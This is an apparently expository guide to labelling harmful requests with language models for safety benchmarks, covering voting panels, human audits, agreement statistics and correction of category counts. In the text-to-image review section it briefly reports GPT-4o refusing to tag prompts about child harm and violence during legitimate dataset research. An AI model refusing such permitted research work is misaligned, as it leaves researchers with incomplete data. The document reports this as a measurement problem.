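Testing the candidates is much better than assuming well-known models will understand local slang. But 50 examples are too few to check six categories separately. If a tenth of them concerned self-harm, the team would have judged each model on that category using five examples. The kappas also describe the individual models, not the majority vote that produced the labels. Chua and colleagues picked the three models for their agreement with people but didn't test whether the models made different mistakes.

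The team translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and copied the labels, so any wrong label from the vote appears four times in the full set of 5,364 examples.

### Models that assign more labels than others

Models on a panel can differ in how readily they apply a category. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, six models labelled nearly 100,000 social media posts about the 2024 US election, using five yes/no categories. The task is like multi-label sorting of requests by harm, except that the models labelled posts.

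| Category | Lowest share of posts labelled | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 32.8% | 58.6% |
| Sensationalism | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| Conspiracy | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Satire | 3.6% | 7.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned more labels than the other models in nearly every category, even though all six had the same definitions. A category's size therefore depends heavily on which model does the labelling.

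The voting rule also affects the size of a category. If all six models had to agree, speculation could cover at most 32.8% of posts, the share that one model gave that label. If one vote were enough, it would cover at least 58.6%. A majority rule would give a share in between, and using Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of a model that applies the label less often would tend to raise it. Builders should compare how often each labeller uses each category before they combine the votes.

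Majority voting helped only a little in this study. For conspiracy, single models agreed with the human majority with kappas of 0.56 to 0.62, while majorities of three models reached 0.60 to 0.65. For speculation, Llama 3.1 8B alone reached 0.37, and the best three-model majority reached 0.36. Majorities of five models agreed with people slightly less than majorities of three.

### DT-Guard: a label for split votes

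Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave split votes a separate label in *DT-Guard*. To train a safety classifier, they collected 1.9 million prompts and responses and had the language model GLM-5.1 label each one. They kept a sample if the model's safety verdict matched the label from the source dataset, and otherwise had GLM-5.1 label it three more times.

When the three new runs agreed on a changed label, an expert reviewed the change, and the team removed the sample if the expert rejected the new label. When the runs split two to one, the sample got the label "Borderline". The final training set has 811,897 samples, of which 44,763 (5.5%) are borderline. The team chose that share when balancing the data, so it doesn't show how common borderline cases are.

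All three votes came from GLM-5.1, so a split shows that one model was inconsistent, not that different models disagreed. The model can split its votes on a clear request or give the same answer three times on an ambiguous one. The experts' review partly compensates for this by covering the unanimous changes, the kind of label that GuardZoo accepted unchecked. But nobody reviewed samples where GLM-5.1 repeated an error in the source label.

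A "borderline" label is useful for training a classifier to recognise doubtful cases. It would be less useful as a harm category, because a request that could be classed as either fraud or a privacy violation is still harmful. For such requests, the builder should record which categories the models voted for.

### Three uses of disagreement

Majority voting makes sense when one labeller has made a mistake, such as overlooking the last line of a long request. It takes little effort and gives every request a label, as long as there is a rule for ties. But a 2–1 vote looks the same as a 3–0 vote in the finished dataset, even if the definition was unclear and the third vote could have gone either way.

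Berlin and Swanda instead treat disagreement as a sign that the definition has a gap. They compare models from different companies, because models from one family share biases. After each revision of the definition, the models label the same test set again, to check that the change has resolved the disagreement without causing new ones.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses a score to decide which texts experts should read first when they revise a codebook. If *p* is the share of *n* models that chose a given label, the score is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all labels, divided by log₂ *n*. With three models, it is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.58 for a 2–1 split and 1 when all three differ. A high score can result from either an unclear definition or a model's mistake, so someone still has to read the text to find out which.

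Disagreement between models is worth keeping when informed people would also disagree. One dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. But models don't reproduce the range of human opinion well. Li and colleagues found that the spread of labels from their 32 models matched the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four randomly drawn human answers would. A 2–1 split among models therefore doesn't mean that a third of people would choose the minority label.

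These uses work best in sequence. Before labelling the whole pool, the builder can run the panel on a few hundred requests and repair the definitions that cause repeated disputes. In the full run, a majority vote can settle low-stakes disputes, and people can decide those in rare or serious categories. The builder should save every vote so that other researchers can apply a different rule.

### What happens when builders drop disputed requests

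Some builders avoid adjudication by keeping only requests with unanimous labels, which can remove a large part of the dataset. Oesterling and colleagues found that every pair of models they compared disagreed on the safety labels of 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three models judged nearly 276,000 responses and all agreed on only 22.4%. They agreed less often on open-ended safety and cybersecurity prompts than on multiple-choice questions, so a unanimity filter would have removed a larger share of the safety material.

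The lost requests usually differ from the rest. Requests with several harms are more likely to cause a dispute because labellers must agree on more categories. If three labellers each recognise an applicable category 90% of the time, independently, all three will recognise a single applicable category 72.9% of the time (0.9³), but two applicable categories only 53.1% of the time (0.9⁶). Indirect requests and requests in dialect are also at risk of being lost. Another curator in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular.

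In an invented example, a panel of models labels 1,000 harmful requests, and people settle the disputes. The model being tested refuses 95% of the undisputed requests but only 75% of the disputed ones, because the disputed ones are less blunt. The table compares the full benchmark with one that leaves out the disputed requests.

| Category | All requests | Disputed | Left after dropping | Refused, all requests | Refused, after dropping |
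|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 300 | 30 (10%) | 270 | 93% | 95% |
| Fraud | 400 | 80 (20%) | 320 | 91% | 95% |
| Privacy | 300 | 150 (50%) | 150 | 85% | 95% |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 740 | 89.8% | 95% |

The privacy category loses half its requests and falls from 30% of the benchmark to 20%. The results no longer show the model's weakness on privacy, and the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse drops from 10.2% to 5%. The unchanged model therefore looks about twice as safe.

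The size of this effect depends on how much harder the disputed requests are. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that people tended to agree on easy language examples and agreed less on those that were hard for strong models. However, *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests automatic judges of AI agents, found that filtering by model judges raised agreement among people but hardly changed their average confidence (from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2). The remaining items were therefore not trivial for people. Neither study used harmful requests, so a builder should measure the difference by testing a few models on disputed and undisputed requests.

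Dropping disputed items is easier to defend in training data than in a benchmark. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a paper on offensive language, cites earlier work in which removing examples with low agreement improved classifiers on four of five tasks, but the classifier is then trained on fewer examples of the contested categories. In a benchmark, it is better to keep the disputed requests, mark them and report their scores separately. In the example, readers would then see that the model refuses 95% of undisputed requests and 75% of disputed ones.

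## Checking labels against human judgement

A panel of models can't reveal a mistake that all its members make, so people have to label some of the requests. In an audit, the builder draws a sample of requests, and people label them without seeing the model's answers and settle their disagreements. The builder then compares their labels with the model's, category by category.

### Drawing the sample

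A random sample contains few requests from rare categories. If a labeller has put 300 of 5,000 requests under privacy, a random sample of 300 will include only about 18 of them. Sampling each assigned category separately, with extra requests from the small ones, is better. The sample should also cover "Other" and the requests that got no label.

Because this oversamples rare categories, the results need weights. In the invented example below, people read 100 requests from each of three assigned categories.

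| Assigned label | Requests in pool | Each one read represents | People chose fraud | People chose hacking | People chose privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3,000 | 30 | 92 | 4 | 4 |
| Hacking | 1,700 | 17 | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Privacy | 300 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The last row gives the precision for privacy, 85%. Recall depends on all three rows, because the first two contain the privacy requests that the labeller missed. People put 99 of the sampled requests under privacy, and the labeller had found 85 of them. With the weights, the labeller found 85 × 3 = 255 of an estimated 4 × 30 + 10 × 17 + 85 × 3 = 545 privacy requests, a recall of 47%. Leaving out the weights would give 86%. Builders can use the same weights to correct the category counts.

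The recall estimate is rough because four requests account for 120 of the 545. The 95% interval for 4 out of 100 runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, and that uncertainty alone would put recall anywhere between 35% and 54%. Reading extra requests from rare categories improves the precision estimates, but a good recall estimate also requires reading many from the large categories.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a model labelled chatbot responses for psychological risk factors. One person then gave 2,959 yes/no labels to 644 of the responses, chosen to include enough of the rare risky ones. The model and the person agreed on 92.4% of the labels, but the paper notes that this figure describes the targeted sample rather than the whole dataset.

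### Labelling without the model's answer

People who see a model's label tend to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers tag 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes from a list of 20. Some saw only the quotes, while others also saw GPT-4's suggestions. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen the suggestions. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while those who saw the suggestions applied it to 19, and the suggestions did not save them time.

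The themes were open to interpretation and the workers weren't experts, so the effect may be smaller for trained people labelling obvious harms. But a request that fits both fraud and cybercrime is also open to interpretation, and a suggested label could determine which category a person chooses.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested people on a task with objective answers. They showed 2,784 people figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, said that the figures came from an AI system, and asked "Is this correct?" The researchers had planted errors in the figures. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules, and most mistakes in harm categories are of this kind.

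Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so people may have missed some errors just because they were hard to spot. But two other results suggest that the figures influenced people's judgement. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures. People also rejected fewer figures, whether right or wrong, when they had to supply the correct value themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

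If reviewers in an audit have to choose a category only when they mark a label "incorrect", accepting a label is easier than rejecting it. If they choose a category for every request, accepting and rejecting take the same effort. The requests should also come in random order, because a reviewer who gets 100 requests from the privacy folder can guess the model's label.

### Settling disputes between people

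People also make mistakes, so at least two should independently label part of the sample. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) did this in *IndicSafe* when they checked GPT-4o's safety verdicts on 60,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, balanced across harm categories, languages and models. More than one person labelled a subset of these, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. GPT-4o's average kappa with the annotators was 0.64, close to the annotators' kappa of 0.67 with each other.

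Leaving out disputed items can change the result. For *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and responses. They judged 17.5% of the undisputed pairs harmful. A fifth rater judged 57 of the disputed pairs harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as mental health counsellors, had two experts rate items without seeing the model's verdicts but excluded items that an expert rated neutral. Those items were probably among the hardest, so the reported agreement is likely too high.

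The person who settles disputes should see the two human labels and the reasons for them, but not the model's label. The builder should keep the original labels, as with a panel's votes.

### The text-to-image review

Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited a labeller as part of *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets*, a study of what safety datasets for image generators contain. They combined eight datasets containing 119,561 prompts in total, nearly half of which came from one set of captions for explicit images. The existing harm labels were inconsistent, with "NSFW" and "sexual content" often meaning the same thing. The team therefore relabelled every prompt using AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risks drawn from government regulations and company policies.

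GPT-4o mini labelled the prompts in two steps. In the first, it chose one of 18 categories, each with a definition and three examples. Sixteen came from the taxonomy's second level. The team added "benign", for prompts without recognisable harmful intent, and "harmful other", for harmful prompts that fitted none of the 16. STAR-1's single "Other" category had combined these two groups. In the second step, GPT-4o mini chose a subcategory within the category it had picked.

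About 49% of the prompts were labelled sexual content, 25.6% benign and 6.56% "harmful other". No other category exceeded 7.72%.

To check the first step, the team drew 1,000 prompts in proportion to the category sizes, then added more until every category had at least 30, for a total of 1,316. The reviewers marked each label correct or incorrect according to the definition in the labelling prompt. They didn't check subcategories because getting 30 prompts for each would have taken too much work. The table shows the estimated share of correct labels with 95% intervals.

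| Assigned category | Prompts checked | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 491 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Criminal activities | 30 | 91% | 79–98% |
| Benign | 258 | 89% | 85–92% |
| Violence and extremism | 33 | 77% | 62–89% |
| Hate and toxicity | 77 | 75% | 65–84% |
| Political usage | 30 | 75% | 59–88% |
| Manipulation | 30 | 72% | 55–86% |
| Privacy | 30 | 66% | 49–81% |
| Child harm, discrimination, security risks, self-harm | 30 each | 62% each | 45–78% |
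| Deception, defamation, economic harm | 30 each | 56% each | 39–73% |
| Harmful other | 66 | 49% | 37–60% |
| Operational misuses | 30 | 41% | 25–58% |
| Fundamental rights | 31 | 39% | 24–56% |

The published figures imply that about 81% of the labels in the sample were correct. Weighting the categories by size raises this to roughly 86%, because sexual content and benign prompts make up three quarters of the collection. Neither figure is much use to someone who wants a single category, such as self-harm, because estimated accuracy is 62% or lower in ten of the 18 categories.

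The review's main finding, that sexual content dominates these datasets, is reliable. Its claims about small categories are less certain. Some of the errors come from the single-label format rather than the model. Many prompts in the fundamental rights category also belonged in other categories, and the team recommends multi-label sorting for future work.

Bavalatti and colleagues also compared the new labels with the datasets' original labels and found widespread disagreement. GPT-4o mini put most prompts originally labelled discrimination under sexual content, and many originally labelled criminal activity under economic harm. The two sets matched best for sexual content, self-harm and hate.

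The team attributes the disagreement to ambiguous prompts and loose definitions. The audit can't show which label was right in each case. Even the 96% for sexual content could mean more than 2,000 mistakes among about 59,000 prompts, possibly including the prompts moved from discrimination.

In a separate step, the team asked GPT-4o for three to five descriptive tags per prompt. It sometimes refused, especially for child harm and violence, with replies such as "I'm sorry, I cannot do this" or "Inappropriate". A program that accepts any text as a tag would record "Inappropriate" as a theme. The review doesn't give the number of refusals, so it is unclear how well the themes it reports for these categories represent the prompts.

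### What "correct" and "incorrect" leave out

Marking assigned labels correct or incorrect measures precision. It can't measure recall, because it doesn't show which category the wrongly labelled prompts belong to.

GPT-4o mini labelled 91 prompts as manipulation, and about 72% of those labels, or 66, were probably right. At the estimated error rates, about 5,700 other prompts were wrongly labelled as sexual content or benign. If 2% of those were really about manipulation, the labeller missed 114 and its recall was at most 37%. If none were, recall could be close to 100%. The audit can't distinguish between these cases. If the reviewers had named the right category for each prompt, the team could have estimated recall by weighting the results.

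The reviewers' task also resembled the "Is this correct?" question in the emissions experiment, so they may have accepted some doubtful labels. They rejected more than half the labels in some categories, but the true precision could still be lower than the figures in the table.

### Intervals for small samples

Suppose people check 30 labels in a category and confirm 27. Bavalatti and colleagues' method starts by treating every precision from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is a Beta(1, 1) distribution. It then adds the number of correct labels to the first parameter and the number of incorrect labels to the second. This gives Beta(28, 4), which has a mean of 28 / (28 + 4) = 0.875. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 0.74 to 0.96, so the category's labels could be fairly unreliable or nearly perfect.

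The familiar formula based on the normal distribution gives 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 0.79 to 1.01. The upper limit is impossible. If all 30 labels were correct, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. In that case, the Beta method gives 0.89 to 0.999.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data. Even with 100 results, "95%" intervals from the normal formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Beta method or the Wilson interval, which is

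(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 27 out of 30, it gives almost the same range as the Beta method. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is a poor substitute in small samples. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), with 30 yes/no results, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 79.7% of the time and Wilson intervals 95.9%.

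Checking more labels by hand narrows the confidence interval slowly. If 90 of 100 labels are correct, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and if 270 of 300 are correct, it runs from about 86% to 93%. Thirty requests per category are enough to identify a category with 40% precision, but not to distinguish 80% precision from 90%.

*DANGERLENS* (2026) shows that a proper report of a human check can be short. A model rated how hazardous certain terms were in the context of a prompt, and a person confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit terms that the model had given its top score. The paper gives this as 97.3%, with a Wilson interval of 92.3% to 99.1%.

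All these formulas require independent items. Thirty requests written from the same template provide less information than 30 unrelated ones, so the interval will be too narrow. The simplest fix is to sample only one request from each template or set of translations.

### High agreement with low kappa

Two labellers can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero. The table below uses invented data in which a model and a person each decide whether each of 1,000 requests involves privacy.

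| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Model: no | 25 | 945 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The model and the person agree on 950 of the 1,000 requests, or 95%. But each answers "no" to the privacy question 97% of the time, so they would agree on 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.18% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.14. This low value is appropriate, because the model found only five of the 30 requests that the person labelled as privacy requests.

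*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap from comparing six models with one another. The models judged responses rather than requests, and there were no gold labels. Some responses answered requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as assessing someone's credit. Gemma 3 27B agreed with the other models on whether these responses were safe 84.6% of the time on average, but its average kappa was only 0.02. Most of the models called nearly all of these responses safe, so they would have agreed often by chance. For responses to requests about violence and other obvious harms, Gemma's agreement was 92.8% and its kappa was 0.64.

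The study recommends reporting both raw agreement and a chance-corrected measure. *MHSafeEval* reports 86.8% raw agreement between the model and one expert, and a kappa of 0.327. These figures would give very different impressions if each were reported alone.

Kappa can also be low for a decent labeller when a category is rare. Suppose a model finds 90% of privacy requests and wrongly flags 3% of the others. Its kappa is 0.87 if half the requests concern privacy, but 0.52 if only 2% do. Kappas are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different mixes of categories, and an audit that oversamples rare categories will usually give a higher kappa for them than the full pool would.

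Some researchers use measures that penalise imbalance less than kappa does. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports both a kappa of 0.664 between its two annotators and a PABAK of 0.851. For yes/no labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1 because most of its labels were expected to be positive. In the privacy table above, PABAK would be 0.90 and AC1 about 0.95, even though the model missed five sixths of the privacy requests. For a rare category, printing the four counts is better because readers can use them to calculate precision, recall and any coefficient they prefer.

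### How well a labeller can do

When people disagree about the right labels, even a perfect labeller can't match all of them. Suppose two people each label 90% of yes/no cases correctly and make independent errors. They agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and a perfect labeller agrees with either of them on 90%. A labeller that scored 97% against one person's labels would probably be making the same mistakes as that person, or the person might have seen its answers. If the gold labels come from a majority vote of three such people, a perfect labeller would agree with about 97% of them.

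Agreement between people is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit, since a good labeller could score above their 82% in this example. In the audit of 1,050 prompt–response pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other 103 and the model 163. The model agreed more closely with the first annotator than the two annotators did with each other, so its score depended heavily on which annotator's labels were treated as correct.

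The limit set by human agreement also differs between categories. In *DisaBench*, people's kappa was only 0.09 for responses expressing pity and 0.18 for those that erased disabled people, while they agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. A labeller's score on pity would therefore be a poor measure of its reliability. Berlin and Swanda found that models may be unanimous more often than people are, so agreement between models can't be used to set this limit.

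*OpenSafeIntent* offers a fairer comparison. Four people rated the severity of harm in a set of responses, and the paper measured how far each person's ratings were from the average of the other three. The model's error was about the same size. For categories, a builder can compare how often each person matches the majority of the others with how often the labeller does.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to set a target before labelling, based on how they will use the labels. A builder who wants scores by category needs a target for each one. If people can't reach the target for a category, the builder needs to revise its definition before trying to improve the model.

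### Keeping a final test separate

An audit often shows how to improve the prompt. In one example from Fang and colleagues, a model scored how specific students' study goals were. It matched the experts on three of ten conversations and scored the other seven one point too high. Its explanations showed that it was also giving goals credit for being measurable. After several revisions of the prompt, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.222 to 0.894.

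Testing a prompt on the same labels used to improve it overstates its accuracy. Suppose a builder tries ten prompts that are all 80% accurate and tests each on 200 requests. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will appear to be about 84% accurate by chance. Testing all ten on the same requests usually makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the gold labels into three parts: 10% to 20% for developing prompts, 40% to 60% for choosing between the finished candidates, and 20% to 30% for a single final test. For rare harms, this can leave very few requests for the test. A builder who has only 30 gold labels for a category should probably try only one or two sensible prompts and save most of the labels for the test.

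### Repeat runs and new model versions

A labeller may give the same request different labels on different days. Switching off random sampling and fixing the random seed, where the provider allows it, reduces this variation but may not remove it. The builder should label the audit sample at least three times with the same prompt and count how many labels change in each category. Fang and colleagues suggest averaging the agreement scores over the runs.

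Rewording a text is a harder test of a model's consistency than repeating an identical prompt. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had models judge ten rewordings of each response. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on different wordings of the same response matched 77.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. A builder can similarly reword or translate a few hundred requests without changing their meaning, and check whether the labels stay the same.

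Stable labels can still be useless. In the same study, GPT-4o mini gave every advice and decision response the same safety verdict in all six languages, so alpha couldn't be calculated.

Providers can also change a model without notice, which makes old labels hard to reproduce. Open models that run on the builder's own computers avoid this problem. With a hosted model, the builder should record the exact version and relabel the audit sample whenever the version changes. Comparing accuracy alone isn't enough, because a new version that corrects 20 of 500 labels and makes 20 correct ones wrong has the same accuracy but has changed 8% of the labels. If the version changes halfway through a project, it is safest to relabel everything with the new one.

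### The minimum to report

A paper that uses model-assigned categories should give readers at least the following.

| Part of the work | What to report |
|---|---|
| Labelling | Exact model version, dates, settings, and the full prompt with its definitions and examples |
| Sample | How the builder chose it, how many requests people read per category, and the weights |
| People | How many there were, their training, whether they saw the model's labels, and how they settled disputes |
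| Human agreement | Raw agreement and kappa for each category, before anyone settled disputes |
| Results | The confusion matrix in counts, with precision, recall and intervals for each category |
| Stability | The share of labels that changed between runs |
| Missing labels | How many there were in each category |

Most of this fits in an appendix. If space is short, the confusion matrix and the sampling weights matter most, because readers can use them to calculate precision and recall for the categories they care about. Fang and colleagues also recommend publishing logs of the prompts and outputs, after removing personal or sensitive material. With harmful requests, that may mean sharing the logs only with other researchers.

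## How labelling errors change a benchmark's contents and scores

The confusion matrix from an audit shows how often the labeller makes errors. A builder can also use it to calculate how those errors changed the dataset and, under some conditions, to correct the totals.

### From error rates to label counts

Every request with a given label comes from some true category. To predict how many requests will get the label, a builder multiplies the size of each true category by the chance that its members get that label, then adds up the results:

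expected count of label *b* = sum over all true categories *a* of *n*(*a*) × *P*(*b* | *a*).

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of requests that truly belong to category *a*, and *P*(*b* | *a*) is the share of them that get label *b*. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) gives the same relation as the true shares multiplied by the confusion matrix. Requests without a label need their own column in the matrix, because the share left unlabelled also differs between categories.

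The table applies the formula to an invented pool of 1,000 requests. The fractions arise because the figures are averages.

| True category | Requests | Labelled fraud | Labelled hacking | Labelled self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 540 (90%) | 48 (8%) | 12 (2%) |
| Hacking | 350 | 52.5 (15%) | 294 (84%) | 3.5 (1%) |
| Self-harm | 50 | 2.5 (5%) | 2.5 (5%) | 45 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 595 | 344.5 | 60.5 |

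The fraud total is almost right, because the category loses 60 requests and gains 55. The self-harm total is 21% too high. The labeller finds 90% of the self-harm requests, but only 45 of the 60.5 requests it labels as self-harm (74%) belong there. Fraud is twelve times as common as self-harm, so mislabelling only 2% of fraud requests as self-harm adds 12 wrong requests to the smaller category. If the pool had contained equal numbers of all three kinds, 97% of the same labeller's self-harm labels would have been right.

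False positives make up a larger share of a category as the category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content in live traffic, but the same arithmetic applies to a benchmark. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items are false positives. Missed violations affect the count less, because missing a tenth of them lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

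In the example, there are 12 fraud requests for every self-harm request, but the labelled ratio is just under 10 to 1. Errors that move requests from large categories to small ones make a pool look more balanced than it is. Such errors would therefore have hidden part of an imbalance like the one in SORRY-Bench's source datasets, not created it. Only a labeller that missed many self-harm requests could have exaggerated the imbalance.

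### What happens to the scores

Suppose model A refuses 60% of fraud requests, 50% of hacking requests and 95% of self-harm requests, whether or not they are labelled correctly. Of the 60.5 requests labelled self-harm, it refuses 12 × 0.60 + 3.5 × 0.50 + 45 × 0.95 = 51.7, or about 85%. The benchmark therefore understates the model's refusal rate on self-harm requests by about ten percentage points.

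The errors can also put two models in the wrong order. In the next table, model B is worse than model A on self-harm but better on fraud and hacking.

| | Fraud | Hacking | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, true refusal rate | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| Model A, measured | 59.3% | 51.7% | 85.5% |
| Model B, true refusal rate | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B, measured | 79.2% | 71.5% | 86.9% |

Model B appears slightly safer than A on self-harm because it refuses more of the fraud and hacking requests mislabelled as self-harm. The overall refusal rates, 58.25% for A and 77% for B, are still correct.

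Many builders draw the same number of requests from each labelled category, but this doesn't remove the mislabelled ones. If the builder in the example draws 50 at random from each category, the self-harm set will contain about 37 requests on self-harm, 10 on fraud and 3 on hacking. Model A's expected refusal rate on that set is still about 85%. The full benchmark of 150 requests will actually contain about 62 on fraud, 50 on hacking and 38 on self-harm. Drawing more requests reduces random variation in the scores, but the share of mislabelled requests stays the same.

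The calculation assumes that model A refuses mislabelled fraud requests as often as other fraud requests. This may be wrong, because a fraud request that the labeller files under self-harm may be unusual, such as a scam aimed at people in a suicidal crisis. If model A refused 90% of those 12 requests instead of 60%, its measured self-harm score would be 91%. A builder can check the assumption by comparing refusal rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled requests in the audit.

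### Correcting the counts

If the builder knows the labelled counts and the error rates, the formula can run backwards. With *F*, *H* and *S* for the true numbers of fraud, hacking and self-harm requests, the example gives three equations:

0.90*F* + 0.15*H* + 0.05*S* = 595

0.08*F* + 0.84*H* + 0.05*S* = 344.5

0.02*F* + 0.01*H* + 0.90*S* = 60.5

The only solution is 600, 350 and 50. Solving such equations amounts to inverting the confusion matrix, which any statistics package can do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for any number of categories, although it mainly covers models that judge responses.

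For one category against all the others, the correction is a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example, the labeller wrongly gives the self-harm label to 15.5 of the 950 other requests, a false-positive rate of 1.63%. The true share is therefore (0.0605 − 0.0163) / (0.90 − 0.0163) = 0.05, or 50 requests in 1,000. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this formula to correct scores that depend on a classifier's verdicts on responses. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, and here it is more than a quarter.

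The builder can correct refusal rates in the same way. Model A refused 352.6 requests labelled fraud, 178.2 labelled hacking and 51.7 labelled self-harm. Solving the three equations with these numbers on the right-hand side gives 360, 175 and 47.5 refusals in the true categories. Dividing 47.5 by the 50 true self-harm requests gives the true refusal rate of 95%. This works only if the model refuses mislabelled requests at the same rate as others in their true category.

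When refusals and labelling errors are related, a simple correction can fail badly. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) simulates a similar problem, in which a classifier's errors on one variable depend on the outcome the variable is supposed to explain. The uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Only two of the four corrections tested gave reliable estimates, and both took the outcome into account.

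### When the correction fails

The example assumes that the builder knows the error rates exactly, but in practice they are estimated from an audit. Suppose people read 100 true fraud requests and find that the labeller put two under self-harm. The 95% Wilson interval for that error rate runs from about 0.5% to 7%. If the other error rates are right, the corrected number of self-harm requests could be from 14 to 60. The uncorrected count of 60.5 may be closer to the truth than the corrected one. If the audit instead covers 1,000 fraud requests and finds 20 such errors, the range narrows to 43 to 55.

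Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing the audit between a rare category and the rest. Under this rule, the audit in the example would include about six requests from other categories for every self-harm request.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the labeller treats two categories almost alike. Suppose a pool of 1,000 requests contains only fraud and cybercrime, and the labeller chooses "fraud" for 55% of true fraud requests and 45% of true cybercrime requests. If 510 requests get the fraud label, the formula gives (0.51 − 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.45) = 60%, or 600 fraud requests. Ten fewer fraud labels would lower the estimate to 500, and a total of 440 would give an impossible −100. Such a result means that the labels contain too little information to separate the categories. If both rates were the same, the denominator would be zero and the formula would give no answer.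 The remedy is to merge the categories or improve their definitions.

Error rates can also differ between source datasets. In the example, the labeller puts 2% of fraud requests under self-harm. If another source describes victims' distress in detail, the rate there might be 6%. With the same true counts, the labeller would put 84.5 of that source's requests under self-harm. Correcting that count with the 2% rate would give about 77 self-harm requests instead of 50. The builder should audit and correct each source separately, then add up the results.

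In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found large differences of this kind when language models judged whether answers were correct. Fiedler measured each judge by its recall minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another model's answers could make the better model appear clearly worse.

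All of these problems get harder with more categories. A matrix for SORRY-Bench's 44 categories has 44 × 43 = 1,892 error rates to estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a task with six categories, 1,000 items and an audit of 200. The correction helped most where the raw count was furthest off. For a category with 250 true members, it reduced the average count from 311.7 to 264.5. But in two of the six categories, the corrected average was about as far from the truth as the raw one. The corrected counts also varied much more between simulations than the raw counts did. Lee and colleagues recommend merging rare categories before applying the correction.

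### Working from precision instead

A builder can also correct the counts without inverting the matrix, by working out which true categories each label's requests belong to. The weighted audit in the previous section worked this way. In the example, 45 of the requests labelled self-harm belong there, and another 2.5 come from each of the other two labels, for a total of 50 true self-harm requests.

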